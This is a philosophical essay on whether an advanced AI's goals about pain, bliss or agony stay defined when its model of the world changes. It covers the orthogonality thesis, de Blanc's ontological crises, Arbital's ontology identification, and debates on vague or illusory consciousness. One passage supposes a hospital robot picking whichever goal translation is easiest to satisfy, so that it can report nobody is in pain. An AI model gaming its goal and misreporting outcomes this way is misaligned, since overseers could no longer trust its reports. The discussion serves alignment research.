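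An agent that gets calculus wrong will soon run into contradictions, or its rockets will miss their targets, but it is not clear that anything similar happens to an agent with false moral beliefs. Gibbard's Caligula, who wants as much suffering as possible, is supposed to be coherent, so an agent that started from his views could reason flawlessly and never arrive at ours. Realists can reply that good reasoning sometimes lets us see new truths, beyond making our existing beliefs consistent. That may be so, but they then need to explain why a mind built very differently would see the same truths, and so far they have mostly assumed that it would.

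A superintelligence that learned that agony is bad might still not care about it. Dung distinguishes being good at moral reasoning from being motivated by it, and thinks only the motivation is a matter of final goals.

The view that understanding suffering would necessarily make an agent care about it requires both moral realism and internalism, which is roughly the view that sincere moral judgements always motivate. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27). The true figure is probably lower, because realists are, in Dung's view, more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists hold a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate only people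 who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and an artificial agent might be neither.

Dung answers the strongest form of internalism by saying that an unmoved machine would simply not count as making moral judgements, and a similar answer applies to Pearce. Pearce holds that anyone who is not profoundly disturbed by torture has not understood it. If being disturbed is part of what he means by "understood", he is right by definition, but a machine could lack this kind of understanding and still know exactly how to torture people. If being disturbed is instead supposed to be an effect of understanding, Pearce is predicting how minds that nobody has built would react, and he needs evidence for that prediction.

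The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, thinks that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to other features may depend on each other, so that it would be hard to remove the first ability from a highly intelligent system without damaging the second. He points to the cognitive deficits found in psychopaths. Dung replies that this would show at most that a superintelligence is good at recognising what is right. He adds that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, so it could hold even if Railton is correct about how machines are likely to develop.

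Humans sometimes change their deepest goals after thinking about them, so Dung needs to explain why machines might not. He suggests that the final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. This is not very convincing as it stands, since people have starved themselves to death for a cause. He also suggests that humans may really be different, because the training of many artificial systems sets their goals separately from their ability to reason. This reply depends on how future systems are trained, which nobody knows.

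Dung thinks the way to undermine the orthogonality thesis is to show that an agent needs certain goals to have or learn certain abilities. For the agony agent, this would mean showing that a mind must oppose suffering to become good at predicting it. Pearce's own description of psychopaths is evidence that a mind can become good at predicting suffering without opposing it.

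## What happens to the goal when the agent's picture of the world changes

Pearce expected that an agent who learned enough about agony would stop wanting it. Learning could also leave an agent unsure what its goal is about. Suppose a hospital robot's final goal is to reduce pain. Its first model of the world contains people, each of whom is either in pain or not. The robot later develops a much more accurate model, which contains only particles, or only the computations that brains perform. The new model has no entry for pain, so the robot can predict what every patient's brain will do without knowing which outcomes it wants.

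*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls a problem like this an ontological crisis. Computer scientists use "ontology" for the states and objects in an agent's model of the world. De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep some region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, and if the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may not include them at all.

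The LessWrong post *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes a hypothetical robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces its model of the world with modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes as input a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it crashes when the new model provides something else.

The post suggests that people are in a similar position with pain. We picture the amount of pain someone feels as a label attached to that person, and our preferences depend on the label. A list of particle positions and velocities has no such labels. An egoist that thought only in terms of particles would also need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish, whereas a person can be selfish just by treating whatever carries the label "self" differently from everything else.

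According to the post, people cope by keeping the everyday picture for deciding what matters and using physics only to improve their predictions, without translating their preferences. This works well in a hospital, but probably wouldn't work in a world where minds could merge, or run as a huge number of copies on unfamiliar hardware.

De Blanc mentions that defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the crisis. AIXI does this, and its inputs stay the same whatever theory it adopts. But people who build machines usually want them to change the outside world. A hospital robot that only wanted low readings from a pain monitor could unplug the monitor. Defining the goal this way wouldn't help the egoist either, since its goal concerns experiences and a machine's "sensory inputs" are just numbers.

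### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. The old utility function U gives a number to each state in the old model. A map φ matches each state x in the new model to a state in the old one, and the new utility function is

U′(x) = U(φ(x))

The agent finds out which old state a new state corresponds to, and values the new state accordingly.

The main task is choosing φ. De Blanc considers simple models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to some state with a certain probability, and the agent receives a signal that depends on that state. He wants φ to depend only on this structure, not on the states' names. If the two models have exactly the same structure, φ should match their states perfectly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly perfect.

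To achieve this, de Blanc uses a second map, from old states to new ones. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also make similar predictions about what the agent will sense. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. He then looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

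De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. A computer program started from random maps between the four-place and five-place models and improved them by small changes. It found several different maps that no small change would improve, and he reports the best from ten attempts.

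In that map, the ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the places next to the ends also correspond. The new middle place has no obvious counterpart, so φ matches it to the second old place with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496. When φ involves probabilities, the new utility is an average:

U′(x) = Σ φ(s | x) × U(s)

where φ(s | x) is the probability with which φ matches new state x to old state s. Since the agent wanted only to be at the right-hand end, the new right-hand end has a utility of 1 and everywhere else has 0, as one would expect. If it had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the new fourth place would have a utility of 1 and the middle place 0.496. The agent would then be about half satisfied with standing in the middle, although it never had an opinion about half-satisfactory places before.

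### Two translations of pain

The corridor has a natural translation because both models describe something with two ends. Pain may be harder to translate. Suppose the hospital robot's old model has two states for each patient, with U(pain) = −1 and U(no pain) = 0. Its new model has four brain states, which differ in whether the brain is receiving a signal of bodily damage and whether it shows a pattern of activity that the robot labels "distress". A map between the models could count either the damage signal or the distress as pain.

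| Brain state | Damage signal | Distress | U′, signal map | U′, distress map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | no | no | 0 | 0 |

So far, every patient the robot has met was either in state 1 and groaning or in state 4 and quiet. Both maps translate state 1 as pain and state 4 as no pain, so they fit the robot's observations equally well.

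The hospital now has 100 patients and two new treatments. A drug would leave 60 patients in state 2 and 40 in state 4. An implant would leave 40 in state 3 and 60 in state 4. With the signal map, the drug has a total utility of −60 and the implant has 0, so the robot chooses the implant. With the distress map, the drug has 0 and the implant has −40, so it chooses the drug.

The robot could try each treatment on a few patients and listen for groans. Suppose patients in states 2 and 3 both groan about half the time. De Blanc's method takes such predictions into account, and a third map, which matches both states to pain with probability 0.5, would predict the groaning better than either of the others. The drug would then have a utility of −30 and the implant −20. The robot can now rank the treatments, but it still doesn't know whether a patient in state 2 is in pain, and it isn't obvious that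 a state in which patients groan half the time should count as half as bad as pain.

Many people would say that the distress map is correct, because pain is bad because of its unpleasantness. State 2 might resemble pain asymbolia, in which patients report pain but don't seem to mind it. An agent whose goal was about agony could agree immediately, since agony is unpleasant by definition. But it would then have to translate "unpleasant" into its new picture of the world. Berridge's experiments on rats showed that brain processes that normally occur together, such as those behind wanting and liking, can occur separately. The robot might discover that "distress" also consists of several processes it had only seen together.

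### Objections to the method

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it works only for certain models and would take too much computation for large ones. He also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change or if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths.

In an online discussion of Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one commenter thought it premature to look for algorithms, because choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical. For example, if one model gives a patient a 50 per cent chance of groaning and the other gives 90 per cent, the divergence is about 0.51 when the first model is treated as true and about 0.37 when the second is. De Blanc specifies which distribution he treats as true in each comparison,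 but he doesn't explain why he uses this measure, and a different one might select a different φ and therefore a different goal.

The method can also preserve distinctions that were too crude. Suppose the old model distinguished only mild from severe pain, while the new one measures pain on a scale from 0 to 100. If φ translates everything below 50 as mild, the robot will work hard to bring one patient down from 50 to 49 and won't care whether another is at 50 or 95. A probabilistic map could smooth out the jump, but de Blanc's method would choose it only if it matched the two models better.

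The most serious limitation for goals about experience may be that the method uses only structure. Smithies and Weiss's affective zombie has no feelings, but its internal states motivate it exactly as ours motivate us. If the robot's new model contained both zombies and ordinary people, the method would give no basis for translating their states differently. People who think experience is nothing more than the right kind of structure will not mind this, but others will say the method has left out what the goal was about.

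### When one theory replaces another

The difficulty of the translation depends on how the two theories are related. Pärnpuu's master's thesis in philosophy, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), divides the problem into several types. In the easiest, a bridge law connects a term in the old theory with a term in the new one, as the molecular theory of heat connects heat with the movements of molecules. An agent that wanted heat could use this law to find out which movements of molecules it now wanted.

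Translation is harder when many different physical states can underlie the same higher-level state. Pärnpuu's example is pain, which a human and a chimpanzee can both feel even if their brains are in different physical states. The agent could list the physical states that count as pain, but it couldn't tell from a list of human and chimpanzee states whether to add something that happens in an octopus. Pärnpuu considers translation harder still when the two theories' concepts are incommensurable, meaning that they don't match up at all.

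Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent that fails to translate its goal. The agent wants as much diamond as possible, but it can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclear physics, its best explanation is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling its camera. It may then ignore the diamonds around it and try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. In effect, it cares only about carbon that isn't made of anything smaller. An agent that wants bliss to exist could go wrong in the same way if it counted only bliss that wasn't made of anything else. It would then be indifferent to anyone whose happiness consisted of brain activity.

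A more sensible diamond maximizer would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. But it would still have to decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Arbital compares this to deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning somebody we should care a lot about. We can know exactly which brain regions and abilities chimpanzees share with us and still have to decide how much these matter. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions would settle the question, perhaps without anybody noticing.

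A commenter on the article suspects the whole problem comes from the artificial example, in which programmers write a definition of diamond directly into the agent's model of the world. A more realistic agent would learn what a word refers to from experience, and could use the same process again when its theory of physics changed. People did something like this with water, which they could recognise long before they knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen.

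This is a good reason to think that a learning agent would not crash, or start caring about universes outside a simulation. The hospital robot might have learned the word "pain" from doctors and patients, and it would keep applying the word to patients in state 1. But since all its examples of pain involved both the damage signal and distress, repeating the learning process would not show whether the word referred to the signal or the distress.

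### Rescuing what was valued

Yudkowsky gives a more general principle in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. If something we value turns out to consist of parts, then by default we should value those parts, suitably arranged, as much as we valued the whole. He presents this as advice about what to value, not as a prediction of what agents will do.

He asks us to imagine that people value warmth for its own sake, and want the world to be warm as well as to feel warm themselves. Scientists then prove that heat is disordered kinetic energy, the random jostling of particles. Imagining particles bumping into each other gives people no pleasant sense of warmth. Some of them despair, because it seems to them that there is no real heat in the universe and that their feeling of warmth is only an illusion caused by fast particles acting on their nerves.

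Others reply that heat is still there in the warm water, and that they now know what it is made of. Nobody thinks socks are unreal because they are made of woven threads. Heat seems different only because most people can't see at a glance how moving particles add up to warmth, as they can with threads and a sock. Yudkowsky recommends that people deliberately imagine warmth when they think of fast-moving particles, until their feelings match what they know about physics.

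On his view, someone who says "there is really no such thing as heat" is recommending that we stop caring about anything that isn't basic, not stating a fact. Physics shows only that heat isn't one of the basic ingredients of the universe, and the recommendation doesn't follow from that. He would say the same to someone who asks what the point of happiness is if it's "just neurons firing".

As a test, Yudkowsky suggests imagining what people would value if they had always known the truth and nobody had told them to be upset about it. This is close to the actual situation with pain, since children now learn at school that pain depends on nerves and the brain, and they dislike it as much as children ever did.

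One commenter on the article objects that heat as we experience it is basic, and that moving particles are only a model of it. This is hard to accept for heat, since the sun melts ice whether or not anybody is there to feel warm, but it is more plausible for pain. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that something could be hot without causing any sensation of warmth, but that nothing could be pain without feeling like pain. So nobody can explain pain the way scientists explained heat, which was partly by separating it from the feeling it causes.

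If this means that pain isn't physical, the robot's theory of particles is incomplete and its goal doesn't need translating. The robot would need laws connecting brain states with feelings, and would have the same trouble finding out about states 2 and 3. If pain is physical, the rescue principle applies to it, although the identity may never feel as obvious as it does with socks.

### Three agents

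Yudkowsky compares three agents that might exist after the discovery about heat. The first is confused. It has positive feelings about warmth and believes that the world consists of particles, but it doesn't know how to reconcile the two and would like to. The second has erased all its feelings about warmth, and neither values warmth nor wants to. The third values disordered kinetic energy the way people used to value warmth.

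The second and third agents are both consistent, and neither wants to become like the other. Yudkowsky therefore admits that a desire for coherence doesn't determine which of them the confused agent should become. He appeals instead to intuitions that most people have before they adopt any theory. It doesn't seem very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere just because the universe isn't made of the things people find easiest to imagine.

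After a discovery about pain, an agent that is against pain could be unsure what to think about brains. It could become an agent that sees nothing in a brain worth preventing, or one that is against certain kinds of brain activity. Most people would prefer the second outcome, but they would be relying on their own opposition to pain. An agent that wants agony could use the same rescue principle to go on wanting it, because the principle preserves whatever goal an agent had, good or bad.

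The appeal to intuition also works only on an agent that is still confused. Yudkowsky says the second agent would be no more impressed by arguments for valuing heat than humans are by arguments for valuing paperclips. He thinks people are perhaps lucky that they can't rewrite their own minds, because someone who has argued himself out of caring about anything still has the old feelings and may recover. Software that could edit its own goals might not get the chance to recover.

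His admission also makes it less likely that a superintelligence would become ethical by looking for coherence, as Petersen hoped. If coherence can't settle whether to keep a goal or drop it, it probably can't settle all the details either.

### What the old goal leaves open

Some rescues are more complicated. Yudkowsky imagines people who valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. After learning that the two are physically quite different, they might go on valuing both, or they might decide that they had cared about only one. The hospital robot has the same choice about the damage signal and distress.

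When an agent's goal refers to something that turns out not to exist, it is sometimes better for the agent to return to the earlier value behind that goal. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and someone might have concluded that caloric was what made warmth valuable. After learning that caloric didn't exist, this person could have started valuing the nearest equivalent, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky thinks it would be more sensible to return to the original liking for warmth and start again. Similarly, someone who wanted to prevent suffering in immortal souls, and then stopped believing in souls, could go back to opposing suffering.

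An experience-focused goal can still be consistent, because each map gives the robot a utility function that satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Before the robot chooses a map, its preferences are incomplete. It can compare outcomes that involve only states 1 and 4, but it can't compare the drug with the implant. Two robots that had always made the same choices could therefore adopt different maps and disagree from then on, without either giving up its original goal.

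Häggström's point that an agent would judge any new goal by its present one doesn't help here, because the robot's present goal is to reduce pain and the robot is trying to find out what that involves. It could give each map a probability of 50 per cent and maximise the average, but this makes sense only if one of the maps is correct. Whether one is correct depends partly on whether words like "pain" and "consciousness" refer to anything definite.

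Arbital suggests that an agent in this position should ask its programmers instead of averaging. The programmers might not know either, and an agent that now describes the world as quantum fields might have trouble identifying them in it.

An agent free to choose might also favor whichever translation was easiest to satisfy. If the robot had already given everyone the drug, the distress map would allow it to report that nobody was in pain. To prevent this, Arbital proposes research on agents that treat the boundaries of their goals as historical facts, which nothing they do now can change. The relevant fact might be what the robot's designers meant by "pain" when they built it. But if the designers, like the robot, had only ever met patients in states 1 and 4, they may not have meant anything precise enough to determine which translation is correct.

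## Whether the goal survives if consciousness is vague or an illusion

The hospital robot could not find out whether a patient in state 2 was in pain, and there may have been no fact about whether the patient was. Some philosophers who think the mind is entirely physical conclude that, for many creatures, there is no fact about whether they are conscious. Others conclude that phenomenal consciousness does not exist. Either view would be a problem for an agent that wanted more bliss in the universe, because its goal would leave some outcomes unranked if the first view is right and would be about something that never happens if the second is.

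Most of these philosophers are discussing which creatures matter morally. An agent can want bliss or agony to exist without having any view on moral status, so only some of their arguments apply to its goal.

### Why there may be no fact

Materialism, or physicalism, is the view that minds are nothing more than ordinary physical processes. The philosopher François Kammerer argues in *Ethics without sentience* (2022) that if materialism is true, there is sometimes no fact of the matter about whether a creature is conscious.

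1. When people attend to their own experiences, these seem simple, non-physical and immediately known. If materialism is true, nothing in the brain is like that.
2. So "consciousness" cannot refer to whatever fits this description. It must refer to some real process that regularly occurs when people notice their experiences.
3. In humans, such a process has several properties at once, some to do with what it does and others to do with the neurons that do it.
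4. Other creatures have processes that share some of these properties and lack others.
5. So in some cases only a decision about how to use the word could settle whether a creature is conscious.

For example, the human brain may make information conscious by broadcasting it to many of its systems at once, including those for speech and decisions. Consciousness would then occur together with both a functional property (the broadcasting) and a neural one (a certain type of activity in brain cells). A computer program could broadcast information in the same way without having the neural property.

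Kammerer stresses that this is not a matter of ignorance, any more than whether a rock that people eat from is really a table. He agrees with the philosopher Jonathan Birch that the word "consciousness" fits at least two natural kinds equally well, one neural and one functional. A natural kind is a division that exists in nature whatever words people use, such as the chemical element that "gold" picks out.

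Ordinary vagueness is less troublesome because it leaves most cases clear. "Bald" is vague because a man can have a borderline number of hairs, but most men are nowhere near the border. A program that broadcasts information just as a brain does poses a different problem, because it is clearly conscious on the functional reading and clearly unconscious on the neural one.

Kammerer then adds a moral premise, that whether a creature matters must have a definite answer, and concludes that consciousness cannot be what makes creatures matter. Even without this premise, the bliss agent's goal leaves some cases undecided if step 5 is true.

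### A dispute about what the word refers to

Dung answers in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024) that materialists have to accept only a little indefiniteness. He points out that the argument depends on "type-B" physicalism, which holds that consciousness is physical but that nobody could work out what an experience is like from a physical description. On this view, the concept of consciousness contains no informative description that could settle whether it refers to the neural kind or the functional one.

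"Type-A" physicalists think that the concept of consciousness contains a description of what it refers to. Dung suggests that this description might include the claims that a creature that reports an object is usually conscious of it, that a machine that merely looks up its responses in a table is not conscious, and that having a brain as complex as a human one is normally enough for consciousness. Such a description can help identify what a word refers to without being a strict definition, just as "clear liquid" helps people identify water although muddy water isn't clear. He adds that people generally think of consciousness as either present or absent, so a correct analysis of the concept should mostly preserve this.

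Dung accepts that some borderline cases would remain, but morality has those anyway. Suppose a woman ought to give $10 a month to charity but has no duty to give a million, and a single cent never makes the difference. Then for some amounts there is no fact about whether she ought to give them. Goals can tolerate borderline cases too, and a few objects that only arguably count as paperclips would not much hinder a paperclip maximizer.

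Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, finds three flaws in this defence. One is that Dung defends only the claim that consciousness sometimes contributes to moral status or value, while the claim under attack was that conscious states matter in a way that their nearest unconscious counterparts do not. The bliss agent's goal resembles this stronger claim, whether or not the claim is true of morality. The agent would give no weight to an unconscious state that worked much like bliss, so it has to know where consciousness stops.

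His reply about reference bears more directly on the goal. He finds it very implausible that the concept of consciousness comes from anything other than introspection, but he argues that an independent description would not do much to settle what the word refers to anyway. If twins called Elias and Ernest avoid being seen together and both introduce themselves to you as Bob, you will think of Bob as one man, who is always either in the room or not. That belief does not make "Bob" refer to Elias rather than Ernest. Similarly, believing that consciousness is one definite thing does not make the word refer to one thing.

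Kammerer argues that the rest of the description does not settle the matter. The claims about human brains and look-up tables fit the neural kind and the functional kind equally well, and other intuitions conflict. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised to do together what the parts of a brain do. Many people find it obvious that such a nation would not be conscious, which favours the neural kind. But many also find it obvious that a woman would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced her brain cells with silicon parts that did the same jobs, which favours the functional kind. Philosophers disagree about how much weight each intuition deserves.

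The third flaw concerns how people know that pain is bad. Dung thinks that introspection could be wrong about whether pain is physical and still be right about its badness. Kammerer replies that pain's badness seemed beyond doubt partly because we seemed to know pain directly, and materialists deny that we do. Kammerer's reply might worry someone who opposes pain only because its badness seems certain, but an agent that wants less pain for its own sake can ignore the question.

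Kammerer is probably right that the ordinary concept doesn't contain enough to decide between broadcasting and neural activity. If it did, people who share it would presumably disagree less about which creatures are conscious. He allows that some precise pattern of intuitions might settle the reference, and objects that no such pattern is widely shared. But a goal belongs to a particular agent, so the pattern behind it doesn't have to be shared. If a bliss agent is firmly disposed to count both the woman with the silicon brain and China, its goal may be definite even though the English word "bliss" is not. Another bliss agent might have the opposite dispositions, and the two would want different things.

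Dung also argues that type-B physicalism is contentious, and that we should give it up rather than deny that consciousness matters or that moral status is mostly definite. This reasoning would not help an agent that had no moral convictions. Such an agent might wish its goal were definite, but that wish would not be evidence that it is.

### Two plans for more bliss

Suppose a bliss agent has no dispositions that favour either reading. It wants there to be more conscious bliss, and the neural and functional kinds fit its idea of consciousness equally well. Plan X would give 1,000 people an hour of bliss. Plan Y would run 10,000 computer programs for an hour, each of which does everything a blissful brain does, but without neurons. Plan Z is like plan X but reaches 900 people.

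| Plan | Blissful beings, neural reading | Blissful beings, functional reading | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 1,000 people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Y: 10,000 programs | 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Z: 900 people | 900 | 900 | 900 |

People count under both readings, because their brains have both properties. So X is better than Y under the neural reading, 1,000 to 0, and worse under the functional reading, 1,000 to 10,000. Studying the programs more closely would not help, since the agent may already know exactly how they work.

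The agent could leave X and Y unranked, and prefer one plan to another only when it is better on both readings. It would then prefer X to Z and have no preference between Y and either of the others. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between X and Y would prefer X if one more person were added to it, whereas this agent would still have no preference, since X would still be worse on the functional reading. The agent's preferences therefore violate completeness, one of the four axioms, and no single utility function represents them. But they do not conflict with one another, and a pair of utility functions, one for each reading, represents them accurately.

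If an agent like this started with plan X, somebody might persuade it to switch to Y and later to Z, since it objects to neither switch. It would then have swapped 1,000 blissful people for 900, which is worse on both readings. It can avoid this by remembering the plans it has given up and refusing any plan that is worse than one of them.

Alternatively, the agent could choose one of the readings by stipulation, as astronomers did when they voted on a definition of "planet". Each reading gives it a complete utility function, so its preferences would be consistent. As Dung explains, moral realists dislike this solution because it makes our obligations depend on an arbitrary choice of words. Arbitrariness is less of a problem for a desire than for an obligation. A seashell collector may have to decide whether river snail shells count, and his collection is no worse for it. But the agent's choice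 would have enormous consequences, because it might replace everybody with programs under the functional reading and switch the programs off under the neural one.

Finally, the agent could give each reading a weight. Let n(w) be the number of blissful beings in outcome w on the neural reading, f(w) the number on the functional reading, and p the weight of the neural reading, between 0 and 1. Then

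u(w) = p × n(w) + (1 − p) × f(w)

Plan X is worth 1,000 whatever p is, and plan Y is worth (1 − p) × 10,000. The agent therefore chooses Y if p is below 0.9 and X if p is above 0.9. Its preferences are consistent, because a weighted sum of two utility functions is another utility function.

In this formula p measures how much the agent cares about each kind of being. It is not a probability, because the agent is not uncertain about which reading is correct, since no hidden fact settles that. Dung reports that Birch looked for a rule for treating creatures whose moral status is indefinite, and found that every available one treated them too much like either creatures that definitely matter or creatures that definitely don't. A weight such as 0.5 avoids both extremes by counting a program half as much as a person. But nothing the agent could discover about programs would show that 0.5 is a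 better weight than 0.05.

### What illusionists deny

Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, explains that they are denying a particular theory of experience, on which pain has a quality that only the sufferer can know and that no description of what the brain does could capture. Illusionists think that pain is real but has no such quality.

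To explain why experience seems to have a simple inner quality, Frankish suggests that everything we perceive sets off a great many changes in attention, expectation, emotion and motivation. On his account, the brain keeps a simplified model of these changes, just as a computer screen shows a picture of a folder instead of the electrical activity behind it. When people introspect, they rely on this model and mistake it for such a quality. He considers the model very useful, as long as nobody thinks it shows how things fundamentally are.

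Galen Strawson objects that if illusionism were true, nobody would ever have suffered, despite all the disease, torture and slavery in history. Frankish answers with the example of epilepsy, which the Greeks called the sacred disease. Hippocrates proposed that it was not a divine affliction, but he did not deny that people had seizures. Strawson would say that this changes the meaning of "consciousness", and Frankish replies that defining a word cannot settle what the thing is.

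Illusionism does not help the agent choose between plans X and Y. Illusionists accept that something real in the brain causes the illusion, and they call the states that people mistake for phenomenal ones "quasi-phenomenal". Kammerer, himself an illusionist, points out that the argument about neural and functional kinds applies to these states too.

### The normative challenge

In an earlier paper, *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, Kammerer asks what illusionists should say about the value of experience. He imagines a man called Piotr, who wakes every night and spends an hour in excruciating pain, unable to move or speak. In the morning he has forgotten everything, and the pain has no lasting effects. Almost everyone judges this bad because of how Piotr feels. Even an illusionist can agree that it would be bad if it happened, just as people who don't believe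 in dragons can agree that dragons would be frightening.

Kammerer thinks illusionists have three options. They can hold that only phenomenal states could be good or bad in themselves, and conclude that nothing real is. They can hold that phenomenal states would be good or bad in themselves but that some other things are too, in which case real pain is still bad, although probably less bad than people suppose. Or they can deny that phenomenal states would have any value in themselves, which is hard to believe after thinking about Piotr. He leans towards the view that pain is somewhat less bad than it seems, and suspects that its badness has to do with our disliking it and wanting it to stop.

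These three views about value correspond to three versions of the agony agent. One wants only phenomenal agony. Another wants phenomenal agony most of all but also gives some weight to the states people actually have. A third never cared whether agony was phenomenal. One could tell them apart by offering them Piotr's zombie twin. The twin's body and brain work exactly like Piotr's, and he wants the hour to end just as desperately, but he feels nothing. The agent that wants only phenomenal agony would have no interest in him. If it became convinced of illusionism, it would conclude that everyone is like the zombie twin and no longer have any reason to hurt people.

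An agent that wanted only to prevent phenomenal suffering would conclude, by the same reasoning, that there had never been any to prevent. Strawson seems to have had something like this in mind when he hoped, in a passage Kammerer quotes, that illusionism would never convince a future roboticist with great power over our lives.

### Wanting to please a god who does not exist

Suppose a woman's final goal is to please a certain god who does not exist. Her goal still has meaning, since she can say what would satisfy it. She may even be right that the god would have preferred a chapel to a car park. The goal is also definite, because there is a fact about how well each outcome satisfies it: none satisfies it at all.

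If illusionism is true, the utility function of an agent that wants only phenomenal bliss assigns 0 to every real outcome. Such a function satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the goal is consistent, even though it never ranks one real outcome above another. An agent that was certain of illusionism and had no other goals would not care what it did.

But an agent is unlikely to be certain of any theory of consciousness. Suppose it thinks illusionism is 99 per cent likely, and that if illusionism is false, one plan would produce 600 hours of phenomenal bliss and another 500. The plans' expected hours of bliss are 0.01 × 600 = 6 and 0.01 × 500 = 5, so it chooses the first plan, as it would if it had never heard of illusionism. Its doubts would affect its behaviour only if it also wanted something else. If it valued a paperclip as much as an hour of bliss, for example, it would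 give up either plan for seven paperclips.

The woman falsely believes that there is a god, but her desire to please him cannot be false, because it is not a belief. If she wanted to please him only so that he would send a good harvest, learning the truth would give her a reason to stop and buy fertiliser instead. But because pleasing him is her final goal, she might still wish there were a god to please. On Velleman's view, she could no longer desire to please him, because she would know that it was impossible.

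Her goal might instead be misdescribed. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer compares consciousness with God, and notes that "God" might turn out to refer to something natural, such as the whole of nature or aliens running a simulation we live in. If the woman discovered the aliens, she might carry on with the chapel for their sake, because she had always wanted to please whoever made the world. Or she might lose interest, because she had wanted to please someone perfectly good. Whether her goal survived would depend on why she had wanted to please the god.

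Frankish gives a reason to think that goals about experience usually survive illusionism. If someone punches him on the nose, he enters a state that he dislikes very much and has learned to call pain. He can recognise this state in himself, and often in others, without a theory of what it is. An agent can likewise want fewer such states to exist without having a theory of them. If it learned what "pain" meant from examples like this one, then on accepting illusionism it would correct its description of its goal but keep the goal, much as Yudkowsky's rescue principle recommends.

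Frankish also doubts that we can imagine Piotr's pain as something different from his zombie twin's. When he tries, he remembers the worst pain he has ever had and adds the thought that no account of the brain's workings could capture it. But if illusionism is true, the pain he remembers was a complicated set of reactions. So he has imagined exactly what the zombie twin goes through and added a theory about it.

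To imagine phenomenal pain on its own, Frankish would have to take away everything that pain does to a person. Piotr would not be tense or frightened, want relief, or even believe that he was in pain. Frankish can't imagine this, and he doesn't find it intuitively worse than having all the reactions without the private quality.

Kammerer describes a case that suggests the opposite. Every night, Andrei is in exactly the same physical and functional state as Piotr, but he feels bliss. If pain were bad only because of such reactions, Andrei would be as badly off as Piotr, which Kammerer finds intuitively unacceptable. Anyone who agrees seems to have some idea of a feeling apart from its effects. An illusionist can answer that this idea comes from the illusion.

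Even if it does, an agent could still make the idea a required part of its goal. That agent would be like the woman who loses interest in the aliens. Most people who oppose suffering are probably not like this. Frankish remarks that believing in illusionism does not make pain any less distressing. A convinced illusionist would presumably still accept an anaesthetic at the dentist's.

### Caring about physical processes

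In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness*, Tomasik (2015) describes how he gave up the usual picture of consciousness but kept his concern about suffering. He thinks "consciousness" is a poor concept for describing what minds do, though he does not deny that people have experiences. He would rather say, for example, that some information in a brain is "globally available", meaning that it reaches the parts that control speech, memory and action. He compares an insect and a human to a toy car and a racing car, which differ greatly in complexity but share some features.

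After describing the world this way, Tomasik decides how much happiness or suffering to attribute to each physical process, and cares about the process accordingly. He calls consciousness a fiction only in the sense that nations are fictions, because people invented the category to organise real things. Many philosophers think that people project moral values onto the world, and Tomasik adds that when people value consciousness, they partly project the consciousness itself too.

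Some attributions of consciousness are still better than others. Tomasik points out that a doll that blinks may look more conscious than a fruit fly, but the fly's 100,000 neurons make it capable of far more. He expects that someone who knew everything a brain was doing could find suffering that the brain's owner had overlooked, because the parts of the brain that produce speech have no access to most of the rest.

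Tomasik in effect extends the method of weights from plans X and Y to everything that exists. He thinks that plants and bacteria have some ethical significance, and that even elementary physical operations might have a little. Very small weights can add up to a large total. If a blissful person counts as 1 and an elementary operation counts as 10⁻²⁰, then 10²⁵ such operations count as 100,000, ten times as much as plan Y on its more favourable reading. A bliss agent with these weights might spend most of its time rearranging matter that hardly anyone would call happy. Its preferences would be consistent, but the result might be very different from what someone who began by wanting people to be happy had in mind.

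Tomasik recommends combining eliminativism with more intuitive ideas about consciousness to avoid mistakes when applying it to moral questions, so the ordinary idea of suffering still partly determines the weights. He also worries that thinking of the world as moving particles could make people less compassionate. He answers, much as Yudkowsky answered people who despaired about heat, that everything that seemed special is still there.

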